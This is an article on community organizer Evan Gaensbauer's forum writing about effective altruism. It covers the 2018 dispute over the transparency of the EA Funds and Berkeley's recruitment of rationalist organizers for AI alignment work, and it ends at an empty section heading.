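# Evan Gaensbauer on the effective altruism movement and AI safety field-building

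## Who Evan Gaensbauer is and how they tell the movement's history

Evan Gaensbauer is a community organizer from Vancouver, Canada, who has written about effective altruism and the people around AI safety since 2014. Gaensbauer writes more about the movement that grew up around AI safety, particularly its money, recruiting and leaders, than about the technical problem of making AI safe. Nearly all of this writing appeared on two web forums, and most of the posts had few readers.

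Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, a course syllabus from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), defines it in much the same way. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) traces the movement's beginnings to two small nonprofits in Oxford: Giving What We Can, which since 2009 has asked people to give away a substantial part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which since 2011 has studied which careers do the most good. Also in 2011, according to the Daily Herald, a group led by the philosopher William MacAskill coined the movement's name and founded CEA, which went on to run much of the movement's shared infrastructure.

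The rationality community is older than the effective altruism movement and overlaps with it. It grew up around LessWrong, a website about how to reason well, and its largest centre is in Berkeley, California. Two organizations there have close ties to the community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once called the Singularity Institute, works on the dangers of highly capable AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Many people in both communities worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

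The EA Forum is effective altruism's counterpart to LessWrong. Readers on both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score is called karma. The EA Forum also has quick takes, which are short, informal posts that Gaensbauer has written often.

### Organizer and forum writer

In the 2014 thread *Welcome to the Effective Altruism Forum*, Gaensbauer wrote that they occasionally organized rationality and effective altruism meetups in Vancouver and had attended CFAR's July 2013 workshop. They expected to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate much of the salary, and had pledged to give at least a tenth of their lifetime income. *Excessive Navel Gazing*, a report on Vancouver's LessWrong group, lists them among the people to ask about events run by local effective altruists and transhumanists.

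Gaensbauer soon began organizing online as well. In *Announcement*, Gaensbauer (2019) offered surveys to match students and beginners with experienced advisers in their field. Gaensbauer has described themselves as the "go-to administrator" of Dank EA Memes, a Facebook group where members joke about the movement.

In January 2023, Gaensbauer disclosed their ties to the movement's institutions in *Evan_Gaensbauer's Quick takes*, a running page they had opened the year before. This was two months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. In 2018 they had received an EA Grant from a CEA programme that has since closed, and had worked for a couple of months as a part-time researcher for the Foundational Research Institute, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation. They had once sat on the board of a new organization,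 now defunct, for a few months and in name only. They had never signed a non-disclosure agreement with any organization in the movement.

From this Gaensbauer concluded that they had "zero conflicts of interest". The list is more useful than that conclusion. In the same quick take, Gaensbauer mentioned many personal friends who worked at EA organizations or with their support, and acknowledged that some people might call these friendships informal conflicts. They wrote the quick take as a preface to a planned series of posts about the movement's inner workings, many of which would have to discuss CEA, Gaensbauer's former funder.

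A reader, Wil Perkins, asked why Gaensbauer was posting such material as quick takes instead of full posts. Gaensbauer answered that they wanted at least some effective altruists to notice these thoughts, but were not ready for the feedback and controversy that full posts would bring. They were also using quick takes to draft longer pieces. Much of their writing about the movement from 2023 on, including the quick takes on its leadership, is therefore deliberately rough.

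Gaensbauer stopped organizing groups in about 2023. In a late 2024 comment preserved on their EA Forum profile, they explained that they were no longer confident about helping the movement grow. They still considered themselves an effective altruist and still took part for what they saw as the movement's redeeming qualities. Local activity continued after they stopped organizing. The announcement *EA Summit* (2025) invited effective altruists from across the Pacific Northwest to a two-day conference in Vancouver that September.

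By April 2026 Gaensbauer had 2,386 karma on the EA Forum and had written 866 comments there. Of the twenty posts Gaensbauer published on the forum between May 2022 and January 2025, eighteen scored under 25, and eleven of those scored 8 or less. The highest-scoring, at 41, was a practical question about how employers outside the movement regard experience gained inside it. These scores are low for a writer with a decade on the site, though karma counts votes, and a post can have more readers than its score suggests. Gaensbauer's best-received post is an earlier criticism of the movement's pooled donation funds.

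### Questions for the record

Many of Gaensbauer's posts ask for a fact about the movement's past or share a document, to make the information public. *Wild Animal Welfare Literature Library* (Gaensbauer, 2018) explicitly aims to gather the scholarship on one neglected subject on a single open forum. Gaensbauer also started a document on the origins of Vancouver's effective altruism and rationality groups. Three posts from 2019 and 2020 took the same approach to organizations in or near Berkeley, with uneven results.

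*Was CFAR always intended to be a distinct organization* (2019) asked whether CFAR's founders had planned a separate organization from the start, or had split from MIRI only after the workshops proved a poor fit there. One respondent, who had not been involved, cited documents from the time. CFAR's articles of incorporation, under its earlier name, Feynman Foundation, are dated 18 July 2011, and the August 2011 version of MIRI's strategic plan mentions encouraging "a new organization" to teach rationality. MIRI had held a first "minicamp" in May and June of that year and was then in the middle of a longer "boot camp". So the plan existed by the end of the first workshop, though perhaps not before it began.

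A second respondent, who had joined in early 2012, remembered a settled plan to gather a group, rely on MIRI for institutional support, and become independent some months later. Someone else had the impression that the plan was more open during the very first camp, and the thread did not resolve this. It did correct the question, which had dated the first workshops to 2012. The EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* says Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, but the legal entity was a year older. These details don't establish how far CFAR's teaching served MIRI's purposes after the split.

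The next day, in *Evidence for Connection Theory*, Gaensbauer (2019) posted a link to an old document supporting Connection Theory, a theory of psychology by Geoff Anders. Anders was the director of Leverage Research, a think tank that had worked with both communities on community-building and reducing existential risk, and his theory was its original philosophy. Gaensbauer shared the document because there was little else online to help people understand or evaluate the theory.

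In the replies, Said Achmiz noted that the document seemed to date from 2011 and asked whether Leverage still endorsed it. Gaensbauer was not confident that Anders still did, but thought the group's current philosophy had evolved out of the theory. They added that much of what people said about Leverage rested on rumour. Another reader, Dagon, pointed out that the document argued for judging the theory by evidence and elegance but did not make clear what the theory claimed. Gaensbauer had no clear statement of its claims to hand and promised to look for one. They wrote that information about Leverage tended to disappear from the web, or at least from its old address, after a couple of years.

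A commenter on *Leverage Research reviewing the basic facts* also found few early materials, and was confident that Leverage had removed its old pages from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of websites, because links to the archived copies had stopped working. The dead links don't prove who removed the pages. But Leverage Research later produced a question-and-answer document with entries headed "What is Connection Theory?" and "Why was Leverage 1.0 secret?", so the group at least accepted that people had reason to ask. Gaensbauer's post saved one document and a link to an archived copy, but it did not establish what the theory said or whether anyone still believed it.

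The third case concerned whether an organization should be labeled EA. The EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes the organization (BERI) as a charity that gives free services to university research groups working to reduce existential risk. Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, set it up in 2017. Gaensbauer (2020) posed the question in *Does the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (self-)identify as an EA-aligned organization?*, and BERI's executive director replied eleven weeks later. The director said that BERI did not explicitly identify that way, but that they would not argue with someone who called it an EA organization. BERI had shared an office with CEA for a year and advertised jobs through 80,000 Hours, and several of its staff, including the director, considered themselves EA-aligned. The director preferred "EA friendly", fearing that an explicit brand would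 put off collaborators who did not share the identity and would encourage an insider-outsider mentality.

Under the LessWrong copy of the question, Ben Pace asked why the label mattered and thought it better to ask what one could expect of BERI. It would probably consider a project on existential risk and probably not one on global poverty, so Pace called it an existential-risk organization and not an EA one. Another commenter, Pablo, disagreed, saying that an organization could work on a single cause and still belong to effective altruism if it had chosen that cause by reasoning rigorously about how to do the most for welfare. Gaensbauer then explained that they were preparing a comparison of grantmakers in effective altruism and neighbouring movements, and expected readers to judge all of them by effective altruism's standards, whether or not the grantmakers accepted those standards. That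 is a fair reason to ask, though Pace's reply was also fair, since a label that doesn't affect what an organization does gives a donor very little information.

In July 2022 Gaensbauer turned from single facts to how effective altruists see their movement. They first proposed a beginner's guide, perhaps a glossary, in *Who Want to Collaborate on an Effective Altruism for Dummies Sequence?*. Three days later they began a series called "Setting the Record Straight on Effective Altruism as a Paradigm". They were prompted by an essay in which Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer from the rationality community, listed 21 assumptions that effective altruism seemed to make. Gaensbauer (2022), in *It's Time to Fix How Effective Altruism Is Perceived*, judged that few, if any, of the 21 were false. They saw the problem as imprecision about where the list was right or wrong and about what effective altruists would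 have to change if an assumption was bad.

Gaensbauer argues more broadly that effective altruists have lacked a shared and true understanding of their own movement for over a decade, and that this has held the movement back. Gaensbauer wrote that correcting one misunderstanding at a time has almost always failed, so the series would correct the picture with enough force to do it "permanently". The diagnosis is plausible, and the BERI thread is a small example of the problem, since three well-informed people could not agree on what counts as an EA organization. But a permanent correction is a lot to expect from a forum series, and the opening post, which scored 10 and drew one comment, didn't reach enough people to achieve it.

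### Where longtermism came from

Gaensbauer's most definite claim about the movement's history concerns longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Gaensbauer made it in an October 2024 quick take, which was a section of a longer draft about the Bay Area's influence on effective altruism elsewhere. The immediate target was JWS, a forum user who had adopted the description "anti-Bay Area EA". People usually use "Bay Area" culture to mean the rationality community, longtermism, and the manners of Silicon Valley start-ups. Gaensbauer described crediting or blaming one region for all of these as "provincialism".

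Gaensbauer argued that "proto-longtermism" took shape in the 2000s on forums such as LessWrong, where Californians may have been the largest group of users, but that it was mainly people in England who turned it into a named, respected philosophy. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both Oxford philosophers, did the most to coin the word and wrote the books. Two Oxford institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute under Nick Bostrom and the Global Priorities Institute, spent years winning it academic and political respect. Nobody at MIRI or CFAR did that work, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker. Gaensbauer concluded that effective altruism is an Anglo-American movement, and that being "pro" or "anti" Bay Area is pointless.

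The forum writer titotal replied that the two sides had never been so separate. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, had worked with one another for decades and had all belonged to the same mailing list of extropians, technological optimists who hoped to overcome the limits of human biology. The real distinction, titotal suggested, was perhaps a "very tiny" cultural one rather than a geographic one.

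This supports Gaensbauer's view that a map is the wrong tool. But it weakens the story that the movement began in America and was completed in England, because some of the Oxford figures had been in the conversation from early on. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", which argued that delays in technological development could mean the loss of an enormous number of future lives, appeared in 2003, six years before LessWrong opened.

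The mailing list does not account for Ord and MacAskill, whom titotal leaves out. They came to the subject as moral philosophers concerned with giving to charity, and they supplied its name and best-known books. Most likely, the ideas came from a small group of futurists on both sides of the Atlantic, and Oxford philosophers later took them up and made them respectable. If so, longtermism was not exported from California, which is most of what Gaensbauer wanted to show.

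Gaensbauer also concludes that it makes no sense to be for or against the Bay Area, but that conclusion needs more support than this. A person can dislike start-up manners or Berkeley's social scene regardless of where longtermism began. Gaensbauer themselves had written in 2022 about changes in relations between Berkeley and communities elsewhere, in a follow-up to an essay called "The Berkeley Community & the Rest of Us".

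## Money: the 2018 dispute over EA Funds and later writing on funders

Gaensbauer's best-received post, which scored 73, was a criticism of EA Funds published on 23 July 2018. CEA had launched these pooled donation funds in February 2017. Donors to a fund leave the choice of charities to its manager. CEA thought a few experts would choose better than many donors who each repeated the same research.

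EA Funds had four funds. Elie Hassenfeld, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, managed the one for global health and development. Lewis Bollard, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, managed the one for animal welfare. Nick Beckstead, also of Open Philanthropy, managed two: the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports work to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from AI, and the EA Community Fund, which supported the movement itself.

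### The complaint

Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, began by noting that Beckstead's two funds had each made one grant in their first seventeen months. The LTFF had given about $14,000 to BERI and reportedly still held over $1 million. The Community Fund had given about $83,000 to EA Sweden and reportedly still held almost $600,000. That spring, Hassenfeld had paid out $1.5 million to a single charity, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, and Bollard had paid out $750,000 to animal groups. Both also answered donors' questions on the forum. They had other jobs too, so being busy could not by itself explain why Beckstead's funds had made so few grants.

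Henry Stanley, a forum member, had already complained about the slow grants in January and again in April. Gaensbauer had emailed CEA, and in April JP Addison, a CEA staff member, replied that plans for more grants, more updates and greater transparency should be out before July. That spring Marek Duda, who was responsible for EA Funds at CEA, promised a detailed post within a couple of weeks. By 22 July neither the plans nor the post had appeared.

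Gaensbauer then compared CEA's description of the funds with Beckstead's plans. On the LTFF's web page, CEA warned off donors who preferred established organizations, because the manager had tended to fund newer ones and "this trend is likely to continue". The Community Fund's page carried a similar warning. But in April Beckstead had written that he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects and expected mostly to support organizations he already knew. He worried that a badly vetted project might represent important ideas poorly, or last long enough to keep a better one from replacing it. He referred small projects to EA Grants, the CEA programme that gave Gaensbauer a grant that year. Its website listed applications as closed, with no date for reopening.

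So neither CEA programme was open to new projects. This is the best-supported part of the complaint, because it rests on CEA's web pages and Beckstead's own update rather than on estimates of the funds' balances.

Gaensbauer made four recommendations:

- Beckstead or CEA's executives should post a new plan for managing the two funds.
- CEA should consider hiring additional managers for each.
- Past and current donors should tell CEA what kinds of projects they wanted to support.
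- Until at least one of these things happened, effective altruists should stop giving to the two funds.

The post also cited Stanley on the cost of delay. Effective altruist organizations had said that they valued a donation a year from now at 12% less than the same donation today. At that rate, holding $1 million for a year would reduce its value to recipients by $120,000, and holding the Community Fund's $600,000 would lose another $72,000. A manager who waits a year would need to find a grant about 14% better than today's to break even (1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.14).

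These figures overstate the loss, because much of the money was recent. Stanley had earlier counted about $348,000 and $206,000 in the two funds. A fairer estimate is about $60,000. It applies the same discount to the $1.44 million that Beckstead eventually granted and assumes a four-month delay, from his April update to the August payout.

CEA's August 2018 update, *EA Funds*, partly defended patience on the grounds that a good grant made later is likely to be better than a rushed one. That is sensible as a general rule, but it is a weak defence of this delay, because Beckstead was busy with larger grants elsewhere rather than holding the money back for a better opportunity.

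### Beckstead's replies

Beckstead replied within a day that he had recently recommended grants that would use up all the money under his control, which had become a higher priority after an influx of cryptocurrency donations. He had made few grants until then because Open Philanthropy had more money and could fund most of the grants he wanted to make, so he had concentrated on his work there. He hoped that EA Grants and BERI would support new projects. He did not plan to change the focus or frequency of his grants, but agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if a suitable one could be found.

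Another commenter guessed that the animal fund was different because Bollard often had grants in mind that Open Philanthropy would not make, and so had a use for extra money, while Beckstead could usually persuade Open Philanthropy, his employer, to make the grants he wanted. If that is right, the LTFF had a design problem from the start, because the manager CEA had picked for his expertise already had access to a much larger budget for the same causes.

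In a second, longer reply, Beckstead addressed what CEA had told donors. When the funds began, he had not decided how to divide the money between new and established organizations. Since then, EA Grants had started, he had met fewer new organizations that he wanted to prioritize than he expected, and Open Philanthropy's support for established ones had grown faster than expected. He acknowledged that this last change was a reason to favour new organizations, but on balance he still preferred established ones.

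He also thought that the main description of the LTFF did not commit him to funding new organizations. It gave the fund's purpose as reducing global catastrophic risks and listed examples of organizations he had supported before. He thought a natural reading was that donors were giving him money to regrant at his discretion. Still, he regretted the warning about established organizations, writing that "likely" had been too strong and "may" would have been better. He had similar regrets about a couple of other statements on the page. He correctly pointed out that the two early grants had gone to new organizations, but together they came to less than $100,000.

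Gaensbauer accepted this explanation, writing that Beckstead's reasons "more than exonerate" him of bad faith, and apologized for the accusations that other commenters had made under the post. They held CEA responsible instead, because it had let the manager run the funds differently from how it described them and had never issued a correction that Gaensbauer knew of. They thought that if a few badly chosen words could cause this much confusion, someone at CEA should have been checking them. Gaensbauer also did not single out the technical staff who ran the website, believing that CEA had never told them to prioritize the funds.

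Gaensbauer still disagreed with Beckstead about the funds' purpose. Gaensbauer thought it reasonable for Beckstead to spend his time on established organizations, and saw that as a reason for CEA to appoint someone else.

### Where the money went

The payout came on 15 August. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), the grant report, lists five recipients.

| Recipient | From the LTFF | From the Community Fund | Total |
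|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | – | $488,994 |
| Founders Pledge | – | $393,939 | $393,939 |
| CEA | $162,537 | $56,061 | $218,598 |
| CFAR | $174,021 | – | $174,021 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | $75,818 | $167,268 |
| **Total** | **$917,002** | **$525,818** | **$1,442,820** |

All five were well known in the movement. Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers, with some extra for MIRI. He suggested that the recipients spend the money on things that would save their employees' time, such as better electronics or childcare, because their work was "much less funding constrained than it used to be". He left out university groups because, he said, their institutions' rules made such spending difficult. A philosopher of science objected that universities can accept money to release researchers from teaching. The head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute,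 which Open Philanthropy funded, replied that Oxford's rules did prohibit paying for childcare or raising salaries to cover it.

The explanation was poorly received. One critic, whose comment Gaensbauer posted anonymously at the critic's request, wondered whether a paragraph and four bullet points for over $1 million was a joke or an insult. Gaensbauer defended the part about pay and childcare, writing that people at these organizations had often given up better careers elsewhere and that it would be unfair to expect them to live as ascetics. But Gaensbauer objected that donors could have picked these charities without help. Another commenter had found that, since the funds began, Beckstead had been the investigator on Open Philanthropy grants of $2.7 million to CEA and $3.75 million to MIRI. Donors who relied on the LTFF's expert to find opportunities they could not find themselves had,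 in effect, added to two of Open Philanthropy's larger grants.

Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA, which received money from both funds. This did not worry Gaensbauer much, since CEA had disclosed it from the beginning. Gaensbauer trusted that Beckstead sincerely believed these grants were best, and so did not consider it a conflict of interest, but thought that paying the same organization from both funds made the distinction between them less clear.

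Gaensbauer judged that the money had been delayed rather than wasted, and that the larger damage was to trust. One reader, who had given to the LTFF every month for over a year, wrote that they would cancel their donations, and might stop donating altogether for now and invest the money. Gaensbauer replied that one incident was no reason to distrust every effective altruist organization.

### How much the post changed

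Two of the post's claims need correcting. First, the balances it gave were too high. CEA explained that its March figures had included money that donors had reported but not yet paid, and that several large "donations" had come from people trying out the website. The biggest error, over $500,000, was in the Animal Welfare Fund. For Beckstead's two funds, one reader put the gap between the March balances and the August grants at 10 to 15%. The LTFF therefore had somewhat less than the reported $1 million, which hardly affects the argument.

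The other mistake is more serious. Gaensbauer wrote that Beckstead had spoken ambiguously of grants in 2019, which would leave most of the money idle for almost two years. But in his April update, which the post quotes at length, Beckstead promised that by 1 July 2018 he would recommend grants using all the available money. The uncertainty about 2019 concerned the round after that. Gaensbauer could fairly have complained that the deadline had passed three weeks earlier without an announcement.

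By October CEA had done much of what Gaensbauer asked. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, CEA replaced Beckstead with a team of five at each of his two funds and kept him as an adviser. Matt Fallshaw, a businessman who had helped build the original LessWrong and EA Forum websites, chaired the LTFF's team, which included Helen Toner and Oliver Habryka. CEA also moved all the funds to three rounds of grants a year. Hassenfeld continued to run the global development fund alone, partly so that it could serve as a control group for the experiment with teams.

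The dates suggest that the post was not responsible for all of these changes, although someone who worked at CEA at the time later credited it, commenting that the problem "would have taken much longer to address otherwise". The post did not cause Beckstead's departure, since he had told CEA that he was interested in stepping down when he drafted his April update. It did not cause the payout either, since he had recommended the grants before he replied to Gaensbauer. The search for successors started in late May, and in mid-June CEA's staff decided to resume work on the platform after months of giving it low priority.

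It probably did bring the explanations forward. CEA regretted waiting until it had good news to announce. When a reader of its October announcement asked for some acknowledgement that the community had foreseen these problems, the announcement's author agreed that feedback from donors and the community had inspired the changes "to a large degree". That feedback includes Stanley's posts as well as Gaensbauer's.

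The dates also strengthen Gaensbauer's complaint about communication. In July, Beckstead described a new manager only as a possibility, although the search for his successor had begun two months earlier. He may not have been free to announce the search, but donors deciding whether to keep giving would have wanted to know about it.

### The fund after 2018

The new team soon did what Beckstead had said he had no time for. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) describes a short open application process, after which the LTFF granted $95,500 to four projects, some new and some established. The managers left the rest of the available money, about $120,000 in total, unspent because they ran out of time to assess other promising applications.

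Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, EA Funds became less transparent by making public grant reports optional for applicants. Its managers had heard from people who were not applying because they did not want a report about themselves online, for instance when they needed money for mental health support. Some donors objected that they could no longer tell what their money was funding. One suggested publishing totals by type of grant without names, which would have met most of the objection with little loss of privacy. A later head of EA Funds wrote that private grants went to private funders, and that the funds suited donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgment. A critic then pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending the funds to most people, few of whom could judge the managers at all.

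The overlap with Open Philanthropy also returned. Years after Beckstead left, the chairs of the LTFF and the movement-building fund had both joined Open Philanthropy's staff, and the two organizations arranged for them to step down as chairs to make the separation clearer.

In 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to close it. The manager who announced the decision gave several reasons. When the fund started, few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several larger grantmakers ran programmes for the same kinds of applicant. The LTFF had relied on grantmakers whose main work was research or running organizations, and they now saw more valuable uses for their time. Many of the grants they most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, companies and work close to politics, created legal trouble or reputational risks for CEA, and the manager had begun to shape decisions around what CEA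 could handle. They also did not want to pass the fund's name to a new team that had yet to earn it, because the fund's record reflected particular people's judgment.

The old managers will still direct up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka started. The rest will seed a new EA Funds programme, the Transformative AI Fund under Lowe Lundin, which makes small early grants and takes applications at any time. In the Commons, evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. A commenter on Gaensbauer's 2018 post had suggested a similar system, in which each cause would have several evaluators and donors could back the ones they trusted. Gaensbauer had also argued there for more than one manager per fund.

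The fund closed partly because, as in 2018, the people best placed to run it had better uses for their time. This time they told donors so and said where the money would go, which was the kind of openness Gaensbauer had asked CEA for.

### Abundance, and Moskovitz's departure

Gaensbauer's next notable post about money was *Increased Availability and Willingness for Deployment of Resources for Effective Altruism and Long-Termism*, published on 29 December 2021. It scored 46 and received one comment.

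The title suits the state of the movement's funding at the time. An analysis from the same year, *Is effective altruism growing?*, estimated that about $46 billion was committed to the movement and that this had grown by 37% a year since 2015. Only around $420 million a year, about 1% of the total, was being donated. The FTX Future Fund opened early in 2022, with Beckstead as its chief executive and most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. *EA and the current funding situation* (2022) expected still more money, but warned that the total could fall a long way, "especially if FTX crashes", which it did by the end of that year.

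That left the movement depending on Good Ventures again. In early 2023, Gaensbauer had described Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as the movement's former "government", with CEA as the police. So when Moskovitz left the EA Forum in 2025, some readers took it as a sign that Good Ventures would withdraw its funding too.

In a quick take of 13 April 2025 that scored 7, Gaensbauer wrote that Moskovitz's departure from the forum and a fall in funding might well go together, but that many effective altruists "may currently be overestimating" how closely. Gaensbauer argued that other wealthy donors had almost always avoided the forum, yet their relations with the movement had stayed fairly stable. The main indicator, they wrote, would be the size and nature of the grants that Good Ventures made over the rest of the year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

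The later evidence tends to support Gaensbauer's view. Anschell (2026), in *Preparing for a Flush Future*, expected the movement's causes to receive much more money soon, and listed Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among the possible sources. Moskovitz is also one of the funders of the first Lightcone Commons round, which expects to give out between $15 million and $25 million, so he was still funding AI safety work a year after leaving the forum. But much of the growth Anschell expected would come from other donors, such as Anthropic's founders and early employees, so total funding could rise even if Good Ventures cut its own. Funding for AI safety is also weak evidence of Good Ventures' support for the movement's other causes. Settling the question would require comparing Good Ventures' 2025 grants to each cause with those from 2024.

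## AI safety field-building: recruitment to Berkeley and the wider public

In 2018, the rationality community had local groups in many cities, but most of the groups researching AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, were in the Bay Area. In *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, Gaensbauer (2018) argued that Berkeley was drawing the most capable members away from other cities' groups faster than those groups could train replacements.

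The post continued an exchange from the year before in the comments on a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz about Berkeley's culture. Several commenters had said that their own groups seemed to be competing with Berkeley, though they had never agreed to. One remembered recruiters implying that anyone unwilling to move soon was not "really" rational.

### How a hub could run out of recruits

Suppose, for example, that a group of 20 people trains two capable new members a year and loses four to Berkeley. It would be gone in ten years, and probably sooner, because the people who leave are often the ones who run the meetings and teach the newcomers. If Berkeley recruited from ten such groups, it would gain 40 people a year for a decade and then none. For most of that decade, people in Berkeley would have no reason to worry.

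By Gaensbauer's argument, even someone who saw local groups purely as recruiting centres for AI alignment should want them to last. Every community loses some members over time, and the Berkeley community had mostly replaced those it lost with people from elsewhere. If enough local groups collapsed at once, it would start to shrink too. As far as Gaensbauer knew, virtually nobody was watching for this.

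The last step of the argument was that if the rationality community declined, some other group might take over the direction of AI alignment, which Gaensbauer thought could be a very bad outcome. When a reader asked why, Gaensbauer answered that the worry assumed that alignment is crucial to reducing existential risk, and that organizations from the rationality community, or helped by it, had the best record of advancing alignment while reasoning carefully. Gaensbauer added that the conclusion did not apply to anyone who rejected either assumption. The second assumption is much weaker than the first, because Gaensbauer did not compare that record with any other group's.

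### The evidence from each city

Gaensbauer drew on their memories of Vancouver, conversations with people from other cities, and comments on Mowshowitz's blog. They did not count any group's members before and after people left.

Melbourne had built one of the strongest communities outside the Bay Area, with charities, start-ups and shared houses. Then most of its core members moved to Berkeley to work on existential risk. Helen Toner, who joined the LTFF's management team later that year, told Gaensbauer that seeing a whole generation leave at once made her uneasy. Effective altruists in Melbourne became more active around that time, and Gaensbauer thought the city's community seemed to be doing well again, but considered it a lucky exception.

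The post gives a number only for Seattle, which lost at least half a dozen people, including some organizers, in less than two years as money reached Berkeley's AI safety organizations. Gaensbauer says a reading group that had worked through the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, then stopped meeting regularly for more than a year.

The reading group's founder disputed this in the comments. They had started the group in 2015, after effective altruism meetups had replaced Seattle's old LessWrong meetup, and had left the city in late 2016. As far as they knew, the group had met every week since. Gaensbauer thanked them and edited the post, but left in the claim that the meetings had lapsed. There may have been a break after the founder moved away, but this claim, one of the post's more specific ones, remains in doubt.

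Vancouver fits the theory least well. Few people left, because Canadians have trouble getting permanent residence in the United States, but Gaensbauer described a loss of morale. Friends who had attended a CFAR workshop and spent several months in the Bay Area in 2013 came home enthusiastic, and several others, including Gaensbauer, went to workshops too. After returning, they decided that nothing similar was possible in Vancouver, and their ambition "transformed into depression". The group recovered only when it stopped comparing itself with Berkeley and worked on its own development.

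All three communities had recovered by the time Gaensbauer wrote, which counts against the idea that they were steadily declining until they disappeared. But groups that had disappeared would have had nobody left to describe what happened, so this sample probably makes recovery look easier than it was. The stories do support the narrower claim that losing several organizers at once can set a group back for years.

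### Absorption by effective altruism

Some rationalists went to Berkeley, but Gaensbauer suggested that many whose main concern was saving the world had simply switched to effective altruism, which offered billions of dollars and a worldwide network. At the time, as Gaensbauer put it, the rationality community's plan for alignment was little more than reading the Sequences and donating to MIRI. In Seattle the organizers began to run effective altruism events instead, and after the departures the two communities more or less merged to survive. Something similar had started in Vancouver in about 2013.

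Gaensbauer did not blame people for switching. They thought effective altruists made better progress on practical goals, though rationalists formed closer bonds. Mowshowitz agreed that effective altruism was partly responsible for the rationality community's loss of focus.

Unlike people who move to Berkeley, those who join their local effective altruists stay in their city and may still work on existential risk. In Seattle, newcomers attracted by effective altruism helped the community recover. Gaensbauer noted in the comments, though, that effective altruist funding, especially from Open Philanthropy, was paying for many of the projects that drew people to the Bay Area. Effective altruists who worked on global poverty also complained that AI alignment and movement-building were taking a disproportionate share of money and talent.

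### Mowshowitz and the view from New York

Mowshowitz took a harsher view than Gaensbauer. In his comments on the original blog post, he wrote that Berkeley was "actively preventing the formation of, and destroying," other communities. Most of the leading rationalists who had started in New York were by then in Berkeley. New York's community had collapsed for years as a result, and after it recovered, it nearly lost its only group space because it had lost two vital members. Under Gaensbauer's post, he added that he would not build anything in New York while Berkeley could raid it, and that someone had tried to recruit him or his wife the day before.

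Others in New York had different views of the city. One member returned from a CFAR workshop in March and began improving the weekly meetup, which had since gained several new people and a second venue. He pointed out that people, including his wife, also moved from the Bay Area to New York. Another member, who hosted the meetup at home, felt it was pointless to build a community anywhere but Berkeley, because committed rationalists would probably move there soon.

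Gaensbauer said that the first of these two had best captured how they wanted rationalists elsewhere to respond. They accepted that Berkeley had contributed to Vancouver's troubles, but saw no point in acting as though anyone there was conspiring to plunder other groups. They thought local groups had to give people reasons to stay. Gaensbauer's account is more plausible than Mowshowitz's if "destroying" implies intent. But Mowshowitz's complaint does not require a conspiracy, because many separate job offers and invitations can empty a group just as well.

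### Objections to the post

One commenter thought that Gaensbauer had confused Berkeley with CFAR's workshops. The commenter said that the thriving community people in Vancouver envied did not exist outside the workshops, and that people in Berkeley also felt low after attending one. Another said that any good workshop or summer camp has this effect. Gaensbauer largely agreed, saying that rationalists from elsewhere tended to visit for workshops, reunions and conferences, so their reports made Berkeley sound exciting all the time. That explains much of what happened in Vancouver, but not why people left Melbourne or Seattle, since they left to take up work.

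Another defence of Berkeley was based on that work. One commenter wrote that existential risk "desperately needs agents", and that this need competes with community-building, which needs the same energetic people. Mowshowitz replied that the right balance depended on how soon the danger would arrive. If there were only a few years left, it might make sense to use everyone up and repair the damage later. But nobody knew how long there was, and money was not short, so he thought it was possible to do both.

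The thread's only statistics came up in an argument about the sizes of hubs. One commenter suggested that hub sizes in a healthy movement should roughly follow a power law, with a few large hubs, more medium-sized ones and many small ones, and feared that the medium-sized ones were missing. A critic pointed to survey data showing that effective altruism already had plenty of medium-sized hubs, including London, Oxford, Seattle and Berlin. He added that an alignment researcher in Japan would probably achieve more by joining an existing group than by starting one, and that "raiding" was an unhelpful word to use when people had chosen to move.

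The first commenter conceded the point about numbers after looking at the data. But surveys count a casual member the same as a full-time organizer. If the most active people leave, a city can lose most of its output while keeping most of its members. This is the strongest version of Gaensbauer's claim, and testing it would require data on who does the work in each city.

People also disagreed about whether moving was good for those who did it. The host of the New York meetup thought most highly committed rationalists would be better off in Berkeley, where friends lived close together. A former Bay Area resident called the area expensive and unpleasant and said they had never felt they belonged there. Gaensbauer's argument holds even if most movers gain, because departures that benefit each person who leaves can together ruin the group they leave.

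Gaensbauer retreated from the largest claim, telling one commenter that a worldwide collapse looked "quite unlikely" for the foreseeable future. In most other countries, subsidized education, visa rules and the cost of American health insurance kept people at home until they had put down roots. The problem was still real, but it was local and worst in American cities.

### The proposed remedy

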